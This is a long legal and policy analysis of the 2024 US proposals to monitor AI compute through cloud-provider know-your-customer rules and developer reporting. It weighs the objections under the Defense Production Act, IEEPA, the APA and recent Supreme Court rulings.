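# Legal Challenges to Compute Governance: The 2024 Objections and the Replies

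## What compute monitoring requires and who examined its legality in 2024

Compute governance is the regulation of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Training a leading model uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Few companies own that many chips, and many developers rent them from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Lu (2025) explains in *Compute Monitoring* that compute appeals to regulators because it is measurable and a small number of firms supply most of it.

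Compute monitoring is the part of compute governance that imposes legal duties to record, report or verify who uses large amounts of compute and for what. The US Department of Commerce proposed two such duties in 2024. The cloud rule, proposed on 29 January, would have required cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report some of the AI models those customers trained. The developer reporting rule, proposed on 11 September, would have required AI developers and owners of very large computing clusters to report on themselves every quarter. Lawyers, trade associations and policy researchers raised objections based on administrative law, privacy statutes, contract and the Constitution. Neither rule took effect, but most of the objections would apply to any similar rule.

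### Compute and the thresholds

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip or cluster. A cluster that sustained 10^20 FLOP per second would complete 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum speed, so one with a maximum of 10^20 FLOP per second would take longer.

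Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set the threshold that most of the American debate refers to. It covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. *The AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about 1/318 of the general threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP and places stricter duties on models above it because it presumes that they pose "systemic risk". Order 14110 also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 FLOP per second, if their machines were in one data centre and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

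Morrison Foerster estimated that a cluster would need around 50,000 H100s, Nvidia's main AI training chip at the time, to reach 10^20 FLOP per second. The firm divided 10^20 by the speed on Nvidia's datasheet, 1,979 teraFLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic (one teraFLOP is 10^12 FLOP). But that speed assumes sparsity, a hardware shortcut that skips half the multiplications when two of every four weights in a model are zero. Ordinary training does not meet that condition. Without the shortcut, the chip runs at about 990 teraFLOP per second, and the cluster needs roughly 101,000 chips. Order 14110 did not specify which speed to use, but the developer reporting rule counted operations "without sparsity". On 16-bit figures, the rule would therefore have covered only clusters about twice as large as the firm's estimate. However, the rule did not specify the number format. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic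 at twice its 16-bit speed, so if 8-bit operations count, the figure is again about 50,000 chips.

### What the cloud rule demanded

The cloud rule applied to any US person who offers "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Federal Register text of the proposal, uses that term broadly to include free trials, US resellers, content delivery networks and proxy services, but not the foreign subsidiaries of US providers.

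Each provider would have had to run a customer identification program, the cloud equivalent of a bank's know-your-customer checks. The provider would collect every prospective customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses used to reach the account. It would then verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreign individual who controlled a customer or owned at least a quarter of it. It would keep the records for two years after the account was last used or closed, and certify the program to Commerce every year. Foreign resellers would need their own programs, and a provider would have to drop any reseller that failed to maintain one.

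Reporting AI training was a separate duty with a shorter deadline. A provider had to report to Commerce within 15 calendar days of a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model whose capabilities could be used for malicious cyber activity. The duty depended on "knowledge", which the proposal defined to include awareness of a high probability. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, another client alert, notes that Commerce could infer such awareness from a provider's wilful blindness.

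The proposal's preamble describes a thin report, containing the customer's identifying details and the fact that a training run exists. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) summarises it that way, and so does Lu. The regulatory text asks for a good deal more. Under its section 7.308 the provider would also state:

- the estimated number of operations in the run, and its expected start and completion dates;
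- the model of the main AI chip;
- the policies that protect the trained model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that someone who copies the model needs;
- any security incident of the past four years that gave someone unauthorised access to weights or source code.

Commerce could then request further information about "activities or risks" of concern to national security, and the provider would have another 15 days to supply it. The text is unclear about whose policies and incidents the last two items cover. If they cover the customer's, a company that only rents out machines would often have to ask the customer for the information.

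The proposal defines the models of concern by what they could do, with examples that run from finding software vulnerabilities to generating disinformation, and sets no compute threshold. It leaves Commerce to publish "technical conditions" later, which "may include" an amount of training compute. This test could be unstable in practice. In one of the proposal's worked examples, a US company agrees to train a model for a foreign client to specifications that fall outside the definition. Partway through, "new insights about the model's capabilities" give the company reason to think the model will meet the definition, and the transaction becomes reportable.

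The emergency-powers statute behind the rule set the penalties. A civil violation could bring a fine of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Providers with an approved program for deterring abuse could get an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the training reports.

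### What the developer reporting rule demanded

The September proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have required companies to report their own activities, not their customers'. It covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and any individual located in the United States. They would have had to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations, and the acquisition or development of any cluster above 10^20 operations per second, whether under way or planned for the next six months. Besides sparsity, the cluster definition differed from Order 14110's by raising the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre.

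Reporting would have two steps. The company would send an email each quarter, on 15 January, April, July and October, naming the activities that met a threshold. Commerce would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. The questions would have to cover at least the company's training activities and the security around them, who owns and holds the model weights and how those weights are protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. A company that stopped crossing the thresholds would still have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

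Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies would exceed the thresholds, all of them well-resourced, and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. It had already sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models, and the quarterly reports would have updated the answers. So the federal government did compel some disclosure about frontier AI development in 2024, even though the standing rule never took effect.

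California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a state version, SB 1047, in February 2024. According to Lu, the bill used a compute threshold to identify "covered models" and required their developers to test them and exercise due diligence. The governor vetoed it.

### Four kinds of information

The legal objections vary with the kind of information the government would receive. Reporting a customer's name raises different problems from reporting what the customer's model can do. Lu distinguishes objective compute metrics, subjective assessments, and access to the customer's own data. Treating account data separately adds a fourth category.

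| Kind of information | Cloud rule | Developer reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Account data: who the customer is and how it pays and connects | Required for all customers, verified for foreign ones, reported with each covered training run | None; companies report on themselves |
| Usage data: how much compute, when, on which machines | Estimated operations, dates and chip model for each covered run | Runs above 10^26 FLOP and clusters above 10^20 FLOP per second, six months ahead |
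| Capability assessments: what a model could do or is meant for | Implied by the definition of a covered model | The developer's own red-team results and other safety information |
| Customer content: code, training data and model weights | Not expressly required | Not expressly required; questions about who holds the weights and how they are protected |

Some items don't fit this scheme neatly. The security policies and past incidents in the cloud rule's report are neither usage data nor content, and they resemble a customer's trade secrets more than anything the provider measures itself. Capability assessments also require different things of developers and cloud providers. A developer hands over test results for its own product, while a cloud provider that reports a customer's model as potentially dangerous has to judge someone else's, perhaps without having seen it.

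That difference explains why most of the legal argument concerns the cloud rule. Lu objects that the proposal required providers to flag models by capability without saying who would determine the capability, or how. On Lu's reading, providers would therefore have to examine customers' inputs, metadata and training data as well as their compute usage. The proposal can also be read more narrowly, because it covered only models that met technical conditions published by Commerce. If those conditions had amounted to a FLOP figure, a provider could have applied them from its usage records without opening customers' files. But Commerce had not committed to a figure, and the worked example about "new insights" supports Lu's reading. Commerce could also have used its open-ended power to request more information to obtain customer content. Lu's concern seems fair as a criticism of the draft, but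 less so as a prediction of what a final rule would have required.

### The Lawfare article

*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, the best-known short treatment of the subject, appeared between the two proposals, on 16 May 2024, on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Diane Bernabei, James Baker and Cosimo Fabrizio wrote it while studying at Harvard Law School. Bernabei and Fabrizio were JD students. Baker, a master's student, had worked at the law firm Allen & Overy and spent five years on technology policy in the British government, including a posting at the embassy in Washington. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) want compute governance to be a prominent part of AI regulation, and they go through the obstacles to show that governments can overcome them.

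The first domestic obstacle is privacy. Private companies fund and carry out almost all AI development, so a government that wants to verify how chips are used has to look inside businesses whose incentives are very different from its own. The article leaves open four questions that it says policymakers must answer before a verification system can work: who the verifiers would be, why anyone should trust them, how they would keep the information secure, and whether exposing it to the government would violate personal privacy or proprietary interests.

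Much of the discussion concerns on-chip mechanisms, functions built into an AI chip that record or prove facts about how the chip is used. Bernabei and colleagues would use them only to check whether a developer is plausibly training its model for the stated purpose. The chip would collect "a limited set of critical information", such as whether a run has passed a compute threshold, or snapshots of the model weights, but would not collect the training data. A threshold check yields usage data, whereas a snapshot of the weights is customer content, and probably the most valuable content an AI company has. Bernabei and colleagues expect companies to resist, and cite Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI over a locked iPhone as a warning. But they also point to the leading laboratories' stated willingness to cooperate. The laboratories had signed voluntary safety commitments with the White House,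 and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called in the Senate for an international agency to verify compute.

An international regime needs the agreement of other governments and their companies, and the article gives reasons to doubt that even allies would consent. France's AI Commission had said that Biden's order would reinforce American dominance by slowing foreign development. Countries with young AI industries, such as South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, may not want a US-led body restricting them, and China would be even harder to bring in. Time is also short. Seven years passed between the first American plan for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, and the speech that opened serious talks. Negotiating the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency took three more years, and bringing it into force took another. The article still ends hopefully, concluding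 that the main constraint on regulating compute is political, not technological.

For a piece with "legal challenges" in its title, there is little law in it. It never mentions the Fourth Amendment, the First Amendment or the Stored Communications Act, the statute that limits what a service provider may give the government. Lu cites the article alongside the claim that forced access to customer data would offend both amendments, but the constitutional argument is Lu's own. The article also treats the thresholds as rates. It glosses the EU's 10^25 as "floating-point operations per second" and refers to models with "10^26 FLOPS capability". A machine that fast would equal a million of the clusters that Order 14110 covered, or some fifty billion H100s even at the higher datasheet speed. The slip does no harm to the article's policy argument, though it would ruin a statute. (Lu makes a similar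 one in a footnote that defines compute as a number of computations per second.)

### Who supplied the detailed arguments

The closer legal work came from law firms and trade associations, which had clients or members to protect. Law firms published mostly descriptive alerts within weeks of each federal action, though Morrison Foerster also asked whether the president had the authority to compel the disclosures. Trade associations filed comments with Commerce. Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) reports 522 submissions on the cloud rule, compared with 21 when Commerce first raised customer identification in 2021. Akin says commenters disagreed about the definition of a large AI model and warned that honest developers would move to foreign providers. Some wanted the rule to cover fewer products, and others wanted Commerce to drop the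 disclosure requirements entirely.

Two of those submissions show the range. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition) represents companies that build and run the internet's infrastructure. Its filing of nearly forty pages, *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), proposes among other things that a provider should be able to rely on a customer's own certification about its AI model. That would move the capability assessment from the provider to the customer, the one party that knows the answer, but it would require trusting the customer. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, accepted the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American servers. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) objected that the proposed measures had several deficiencies and would not work. Industry comments on cost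 deserve some caution because the commenters have an obvious interest, but that interest has no bearing on whether a statutory conflict exists.

The fullest constitutional analysis came later, in a student Note by Lu published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in autumn 2025. Lu assesses the Fourth Amendment claims that cloud customers might bring and the First Amendment claims that providers might bring, for each type of information the government might demand. Lu concludes that the government can probably require objective metrics, such as processing power used or training time, but that demands for subjective assessments or for tools to decrypt customer data raise serious constitutional problems.

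### What became of the rules

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation also ended the order's reporting requirements for developers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. By then agencies had finished much of the work the order assigned. An industry policy director told IAPP, for *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, that the completed items would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced them. Neither of the two proposed rules was complete. The developer reporting rule existed to carry out Order 14110 and lost its mandate that day. The cloud rule lost the part of its mandate that covered training reports and reseller duties, which came from Order 14110. Its identity checks came from Order 13984, which Trump had signed in January 2021 and which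 the revocation did not affect.

Both 2024 proposals are probably dormant. In April 2024 Akin expected Commerce to issue a final cloud rule, but none came. In March 2025 *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted, and Lu was still calling it a draft that autumn. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, which lists the trade-related rules that Commerce planned, completed or withdrew in 2025, includes neither proposal. Significant rules go to the White House for review before publication, and neither proposal was among the 187 pending there in early December 2026, according to the government's *Executive Order Review Search Results*. There is also no sign that either was formally withdrawn. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws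 Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) covers the March 2026 withdrawal of a different draft rule, on chip exports.

Export law has not filled the gap. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on worldwide exports of AI chips, and would not enforce it in the meantime. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concludes that after the formal rescission no US export control would restrict renting out cloud computing. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* describes a policy of the same month that covers the chips themselves, under which an exporter who knows that advanced chips will train AI models may need a licence. That policy depends on what the exporter knows about the chips' use, not on a count of FLOP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy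 for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has since changed how the government reviews applications for such licences.

California now imposes the clearest duty tied to a compute threshold. In September 2025, a year after the veto of SB 1047, the state enacted a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest of them must also publish a safety framework. The law does not require cloud providers to report their customers' training runs. American developers who offer their models in the European Union also fall under the AI Act, which has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations.

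## Finding legal authority for the rule and adopting it properly

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It binds a private company only when the president is using a power granted by the Constitution or an act of Congress. Morrison Foerster began its analysis of Order 14110 with that principle. The Supreme Court enforced the limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), after President Truman seized the country's steel mills to stop a strike from interrupting supplies during the Korean War. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, allowed the government to take private property on certain conditions. The government admitted it had not met those conditions, and the Court held the seizure unlawful.

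Biden named a statute for each of the 2024 rules. The developer reporting rule rested on the DPA, and the cloud rule rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on foreign transactions during a declared emergency. A company could challenge either rule by arguing that the statute did not authorize it, which only Congress could fix, or that Commerce had adopted it improperly, which Commerce could fix by starting again. Arguments about improper adoption mostly rest on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make rules and lets courts set aside those that are "arbitrary and capricious".

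### Whether the DPA covers a survey of AI developers

Most of the DPA concerns production. Title I lets the government require suppliers to fill its orders first, and Title III lets it pay companies to expand capacity. Section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555), in Title VII, lets the president demand information, reports and records from any person, and inspect their books and premises, "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act. The section also covers "industry studies" of how well American industry could meet the country's defence needs. The Congressional Research Service's briefing for Congress, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), explains that the president has this power because he or she may need a detailed understanding of what industry can do before using the rest of the Act.

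Section 705 therefore depends on what counts as "national defense". The Act defines the term as "programs for military and energy production or construction", military or infrastructure aid to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, "and any directly related activity". The definition also covers emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". It does not list AI, so a government lawyer would have to argue that AI counts as a component of military production, a matter of homeland security, or critical infrastructure, which the Act defines to include vital systems "whether physical or cyber-based".

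The case for the developer reporting rule starts with the breadth of that wording. Section 705 applies to "any person", so Commerce can survey companies that have no defence contracts. It has long used the section for compulsory surveys of whole industries, including one on the supply of older types of computer chip that it launched around the start of 2024. In the September proposal it presented the AI reports as another such survey. Commerce said it needed to know how many companies could build the most capable models, so that it could judge whether the government should stimulate their development, and whether the models were secure and reliable enough for the armed forces and their suppliers. Questions about training runs, clusters and the security of model weights fit that purpose easily, but red-team results fit less well, because a test of whether a model helps amateurs make a biological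 weapon mainly concerns danger to the public. Even so, a military buyer would also want to know how a product fails.

*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, makes the fullest case against relying on the Act. Mehra, then a law student at Yale, accepts that section 705 gives the president "significant discretion" over reporting, but argues that this discretion serves only the Act's purpose of ensuring that goods and services critical to national defense are available. From Korean War contracts to ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, presidents have generally used the Act to deal with tangible shortages. AI is not in short supply, and by Mehra's figures the market produced more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after Order 14110. Mehra also finds the order's aims too remote from defence, since they include labelling AI-generated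 content and preventing discrimination and the displacement of workers. On this view, the government wanted the information to design future regulation of AI.

The objection about aims is weaker than it looks because the passages Mehra quotes come from the opening statements of purpose and policy in a very long order. Section 4.2, which required the reports, had the narrower aim of ensuring "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. A court would give more weight to that aim, and to Commerce's reasons in the September proposal, than to the opening statements.

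The argument from shortages also applies a condition from Title I of the Act to section 705. Under Title I, the president must find that a material is scarce before controlling its distribution in the civilian market. Section 705 has no such condition for industry studies. It would be odd to require one, because the government uses these studies to find out whether there is a shortage.

Mehra's suspicion about the real motive is harder to dismiss. Biden described the order as the "most sweeping actions ever taken to protect Americans" from AI's potential risks, which suggests a purpose beyond surveying industrial capacity. Courts sometimes examine whether an agency's official reason is its real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court set aside the same department's decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the explanation appeared contrived.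 A challenger could have cited Biden's public statements to argue that the industrial survey was a pretext for safety regulation. Commerce could have answered that a survey may serve two purposes, as long as the lawful one is genuine.

Mehra would require any new order to have a concrete "nexus" with national defence, address a specific threat, and tie its measures to tangible defence needs. The nexus test comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order that President Clinton had issued under a different statute, on government procurement. The court struck down the order because it conflicted with labour law, so its remarks about nexus did not decide the case, but they are still a fair guide to how a court might read a broadly worded grant of power.

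Even on this stricter test, much of the developer reporting rule might survive. Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. The brief's examples of lawful orders include one requiring developers to train models that can counter attacks on defence networks, which would intrude on a developer far more than a quarterly report.

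Recent practice also supports a broad reading of "national defense". In October 2026 the Trump administration announced $42 million in DPA money to help complete a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). It had already set aside up to $425 million for upgrades at 13 coal-fired power plants. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticises administrations of both parties for subsidising favoured industries under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense".

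These examples support AI reporting less than they might seem to. The statutory definition names energy production, so it covers a pipeline without any creative reading. Subsidies are also rarely challenged in court because the companies that receive the money have no reason to sue, while every company that must file a compulsory report has a reason to test the statute in court.

### What the courts changed in 2024

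For forty years, under a rule known as *Chevron* deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court ended that practice on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, but they need not accept it merely because it is reasonable. The ruling came after comments had closed on Commerce's proposed cloud rule and before Commerce proposed its developer reporting rule.

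*Loper Bright* leaves intact the discretion that Congress expressly grants to the executive. The court decides the limits of the grant, then checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Section 705 makes such a grant with the phrase "in his discretion". A court would decide without deference whether the DPA allows a standing survey of AI developers. If it does, Commerce would keep considerable freedom over what it asks and how often. The loss of deference therefore matters most for the Act's general terms, especially "national defense", and much less for details such as a 10^26 threshold or a quarterly deadline.

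Mehra also relies on the major questions doctrine, under which a court expects clear authorisation from Congress before it accepts that an agency holds a power of great economic or political significance. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court refused to read an old clean-air provision as authority to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. Mehra argues that Biden's order could trigger the doctrine because reporting might require costly compliance staff and delay new products. Mehra cites the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024 as a sign of political significance.

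The economic half of that argument has little support. Mehra concedes that dollar figures are not readily available, and Commerce estimated that the developer reporting rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. Even at $500 an hour, that is $2.5 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of training one leading model. The estimate may be low, but even a hundred times that amount would be far less than the sums in the Court's other cases. In 2023 the Court used the doctrine against a plan to cancel about $430 billion in student debt. Political significance is easier to show for AI, but requiring developers to answer questions is a modest use of power compared with a ban or a licensing system. If Commerce had used section 705 to make developers pass a safety test before release, the doctrine would have been a much more serious threat.

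### The DPA in 2025 and 2026

Congress has to keep renewing the DPA. According to the Congressional Research Service, it has done so at least 53 times since 1950, and the Act's main powers lapsed from October to November 2025 before Congress restored them until 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft dated 2 August, would move that date to 11 December 2026. According to the Congressional Record (2026), the stopgap funding law that followed has a division of the same name. It became law on 2 September. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports votes of 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House. The administration certainly acted as though its powers continued when it announced the October energy projects. As of early December 2026, the Act will probably expire again within days unless Congress extends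 it.

The power to collect information might survive a lapse in the Act for a time. Section 705 gives the president that power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the Act's expiry clause covers most of Title VII, including section 705, so a company that received a survey during a lapse could argue that the power had expired too.

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would extend the main powers to 30 September 2031. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill. The Congressional Research Service identifies several changes that bear on compute monitoring:

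- The maximum fine for refusing to supply information would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, and so would the fine for breaching the confidentiality of what companies supply.
- The president could no longer use the information power to obtain sensitive personally identifiable information, which the bill defines as information whose loss or disclosure could cause substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness.
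- The definition of national defense would expand to cover preparation for public health emergencies.
- A new subcommittee on emerging technology would study how AI and other fields affect national defense.

The higher fine matters because $10,000 is negligible to a company that spends billions on chips. The limit on personal information would hardly affect the developer reporting rule, under which companies describe their own models and machines, but it could prevent a future administration from using the DPA to collect cloud customers' account data. Identity checks would then have to rest on IEEPA or a new statute. The bill would not settle whether AI falls within "national defense", though the added wording on public health emergencies might help justify requiring reports on what models can do in biology.

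The most heated dispute over the DPA and AI concerned how the government could use a model, and had little to do with information. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department did not carry out the threat that month and instead moved to label the company a supply-chain risk.

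A demand like that would have to rest mainly on Title I, the power over orders and supply. Biden's use of section 705 would have made a developer describe its models to the government, while the Pentagon's demand would have made a developer supply a model on terms it had refused. Title I normally puts a government order ahead of other customers' orders for something the company already sells, and Commerce's regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply. The Pentagon's demand would therefore raise the question of whether Claude without its usage restrictions is the same item as Claude with them, which a reporting duty does not. A ruling against the Pentagon's theory would thus have little bearing on whether surveys are legal. H.R. 7688 would also treat the two powers differently, confining Title I to declared emergencies and natural disasters but leaving the basic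 power to gather information in place. Presidents keep dozens of declared emergencies in force, though, so the new condition might not restrain them much.

### Whether IEEPA reaches American customers

Under IEEPA, the president gains powers over foreign dealings by declaring a national emergency about a threat from abroad. The emergency behind the cloud rule dates from 2015 and concerns malicious cyber activity. Section 1702(a)(1)(B) of title 50 lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest".

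i2Coalition argued that the cloud rule exceeded this power because it would regulate dealings between Americans. A provider had to verify the identity of foreign customers, but it could not know who was foreign without checking everybody. A US customer's account left the scheme only after the provider had verified that the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A company in Ohio that rented servers from a company in Virginia would therefore have to prove its nationality, although no foreigner had an interest in the transaction. The coalition cited *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court held that IEEPA did not itself authorise President Reagan to suspend Americans' lawsuits against Iran. (The Court upheld the suspension anyway, because Congress had long accepted settlements of that kind.)

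The coalition did not address the record-keeping power in section 1702(a)(2). That paragraph lets the president require "any person" to keep a full record of covered transactions and to supply complete information about them before, during or after they take place. It also covers information "otherwise necessary to enforce" the main powers. If a provider can identify its foreign customers only by asking all of its customers, asking them all is arguably necessary to enforce those powers. Sanctions under IEEPA already have a similar effect, because a bank must screen everyone to be sure of avoiding a forbidden foreign client.

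That reply covers only part of the rule. A sanctions regulation forbids a dealing and generally leaves the bank to decide how to comply. The cloud rule would have prescribed the screening, including for customers who turned out to be American. A power to make people keep records and hand over information does not clearly include making them collect information they never had. Commerce would have needed to combine paragraph (2) with its power to "regulate" foreign transactions and with section 1704, which allows regulations necessary to exercise the Act's powers. That combination is plausible, but it looks weaker as the domestic burden grows. The rule would impose little on domestic transactions if a provider could treat a customer with a US billing address as American. But if the provider had to inspect everyone's documents and trace owners of a 25 per cent stake, the rule would start to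 look like a general identification law in which the foreign purpose was only a small part.

None of this seriously weakens the other half of the cloud rule, the reports on AI training, which applied only to transactions with foreign persons. A foreign company that rents American machines to train a model has an interest in the rental contract, its data and the resulting model, so the transaction falls within the Act's ordinary terms. Paragraph (2) almost explicitly authorises a report on it.

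### The exclusion for information

i2Coalition's other argument applies to foreign customers too. IEEPA denies the president authority to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this exclusion in 1988 to protect the exchange of books, films and news with countries under sanctions, and later widened it to cover any format or medium. The coalition pointed out that the cloud rule covered proxy services and domain name resolution, which help move information across borders. Identity checks would make those services more expensive for foreigners, and some would lose access because a provider could not verify them. According to the coalition, that was indirect regulation of information.

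The argument has real support in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), which the coalition cited on a different point. In that case, a federal trial court blocked Commerce's attempt to use IEEPA to shut down the video app in the United States. The government said it was prohibiting business transactions, such as hosting and app-store distribution. The court held that the prohibitions would at least indirectly regulate the exchange of informational materials, and so probably exceeded the statute.

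The TikTok prohibitions would have stopped the exchange altogether, while an identity check usually would not. If any added burden counted as indirect regulation, IEEPA would authorize almost no regulation of telecommunications or computing, which seems unlikely to be what Congress meant. The exclusion is most persuasive against the rule's treatment of proxy services, whose whole function is to relay data, and least persuasive against a requirement to report rented AI chips, because a training customer is buying computation.

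Model weights complicate this, because a trained model is a file of numbers, and sending it abroad looks like exporting information. In its sanctions regulations, the Treasury interprets the exclusion as protecting only work that was "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. Under that interpretation, the exclusion would not cover a contract to train a new model. After *Loper Bright*, however, a court would not have to defer to the Treasury's interpretation. The statute also leaves some exports subject to national security controls, which might cover powerful models. A rule could avoid most of the problem by requiring a report on the rental without regulating the model's transfer.

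### What the tariff ruling changes

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The administration had relied on the Act's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The majority answered that a tariff is a tax, that the Act's long list of powers does not mention taxes or duties, and that no earlier president had read the Act to authorise tariffs in nearly fifty years.

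By that reasoning, IEEPA supports a reporting duty much more clearly than a tariff. Congress wrote a power to require records and reports into the statute, and the Treasury has relied on it for years to collect reports on blocked property. The holding does not narrow paragraph (2). But the ruling makes it riskier to rely on the word "regulate" for the parts of the cloud rule that go beyond records and reports, such as the duty to verify American customers or to cut off a reseller that lacks its own identification program.

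The ruling also weakens an assumption that many lawyers made about the major questions doctrine. Mehra argued in January 2025 that statutes touching on foreign affairs were less exposed to it, because the president has independent constitutional powers there. In *Learning Resources*, Chief Justice Roberts applied the doctrine to IEEPA and saw no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs, but only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. The other three in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough, and the dissenters would have kept the doctrine out of foreign affairs, so the question is still open. Identity checks on every customer of a large part of the internet industry might be significant enough to trigger the doctrine, but a report on a handful of foreign training runs almost certainly would not be.

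### Technical conditions without public comment

Under the APA, an agency must normally publish a proposal and consider public comments before it creates a binding rule. It can skip these steps for an "interpretative" rule, which only explains duties that already exist. Commerce regarded the cloud rule's technical conditions for AI models as interpretations and planned to publish them later without a comment period. i2Coalition disagreed, because the conditions would determine who had to report and nobody could derive them from the vague phrase they were meant to explain.

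The coalition's cases include *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), which closely fits this dispute. An Agriculture Department regulation required animal enclosures to be strong enough to contain the animals. The department then told a dealer in lions and tigers that his perimeter fence had to be eight feet high, and called this an interpretation of the regulation. The appeals court held that the department needed public comment first, because the eight-foot figure could not be derived from the word "strong". A compute threshold has the same problem, because the words "capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity" don't determine whether the threshold should be 10^26 operations or 10^25.

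Commerce had one possible way to avoid notice and comment. The APA exempts rules "to the extent" that they involve a military or foreign affairs function, and the Treasury routinely invokes this exemption for sanctions under IEEPA. The coalition doesn't mention the exemption in its legal argument. Relying on it would be risky for a rule directed at American cloud companies, since courts generally require a clear and direct connection with foreign affairs. It would be much safer to propose a number and take comments on it, though this would add a few months each time the number changed.

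The developer reporting rule was less vulnerable here. The DPA exempts its regulations from the APA's rulemaking sections but itself requires at least 30 days for public comment. Commerce published its thresholds in the September proposal. Courts could still have reviewed the final rule for arbitrariness.

### Undefined terms

An agency can hold a comment period and still produce a rule too vague to defend. The cloud rule defined its central term by the customer's ability to run "software that is not predefined", but did not define "predefined". i2Coalition showed that the phrase could cover a blogging platform or a folder for sharing family photographs, since both let users upload code of a sort. The Motion Picture Association, which wanted broad coverage, had read the concept to include web hosting and domain registration services.

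Commerce's commentary added to the confusion. Commerce counted "proxy services" as covered, which might include virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt users' connections, although a VPN customer cannot run software on the provider's machines. It included services that look up domain names but excluded those that register them, though many companies sell the two together. The term "reseller" was also unclear. Many web services run on rented cloud capacity, and a company that built one could not tell whether it was reselling infrastructure or selling its own product.

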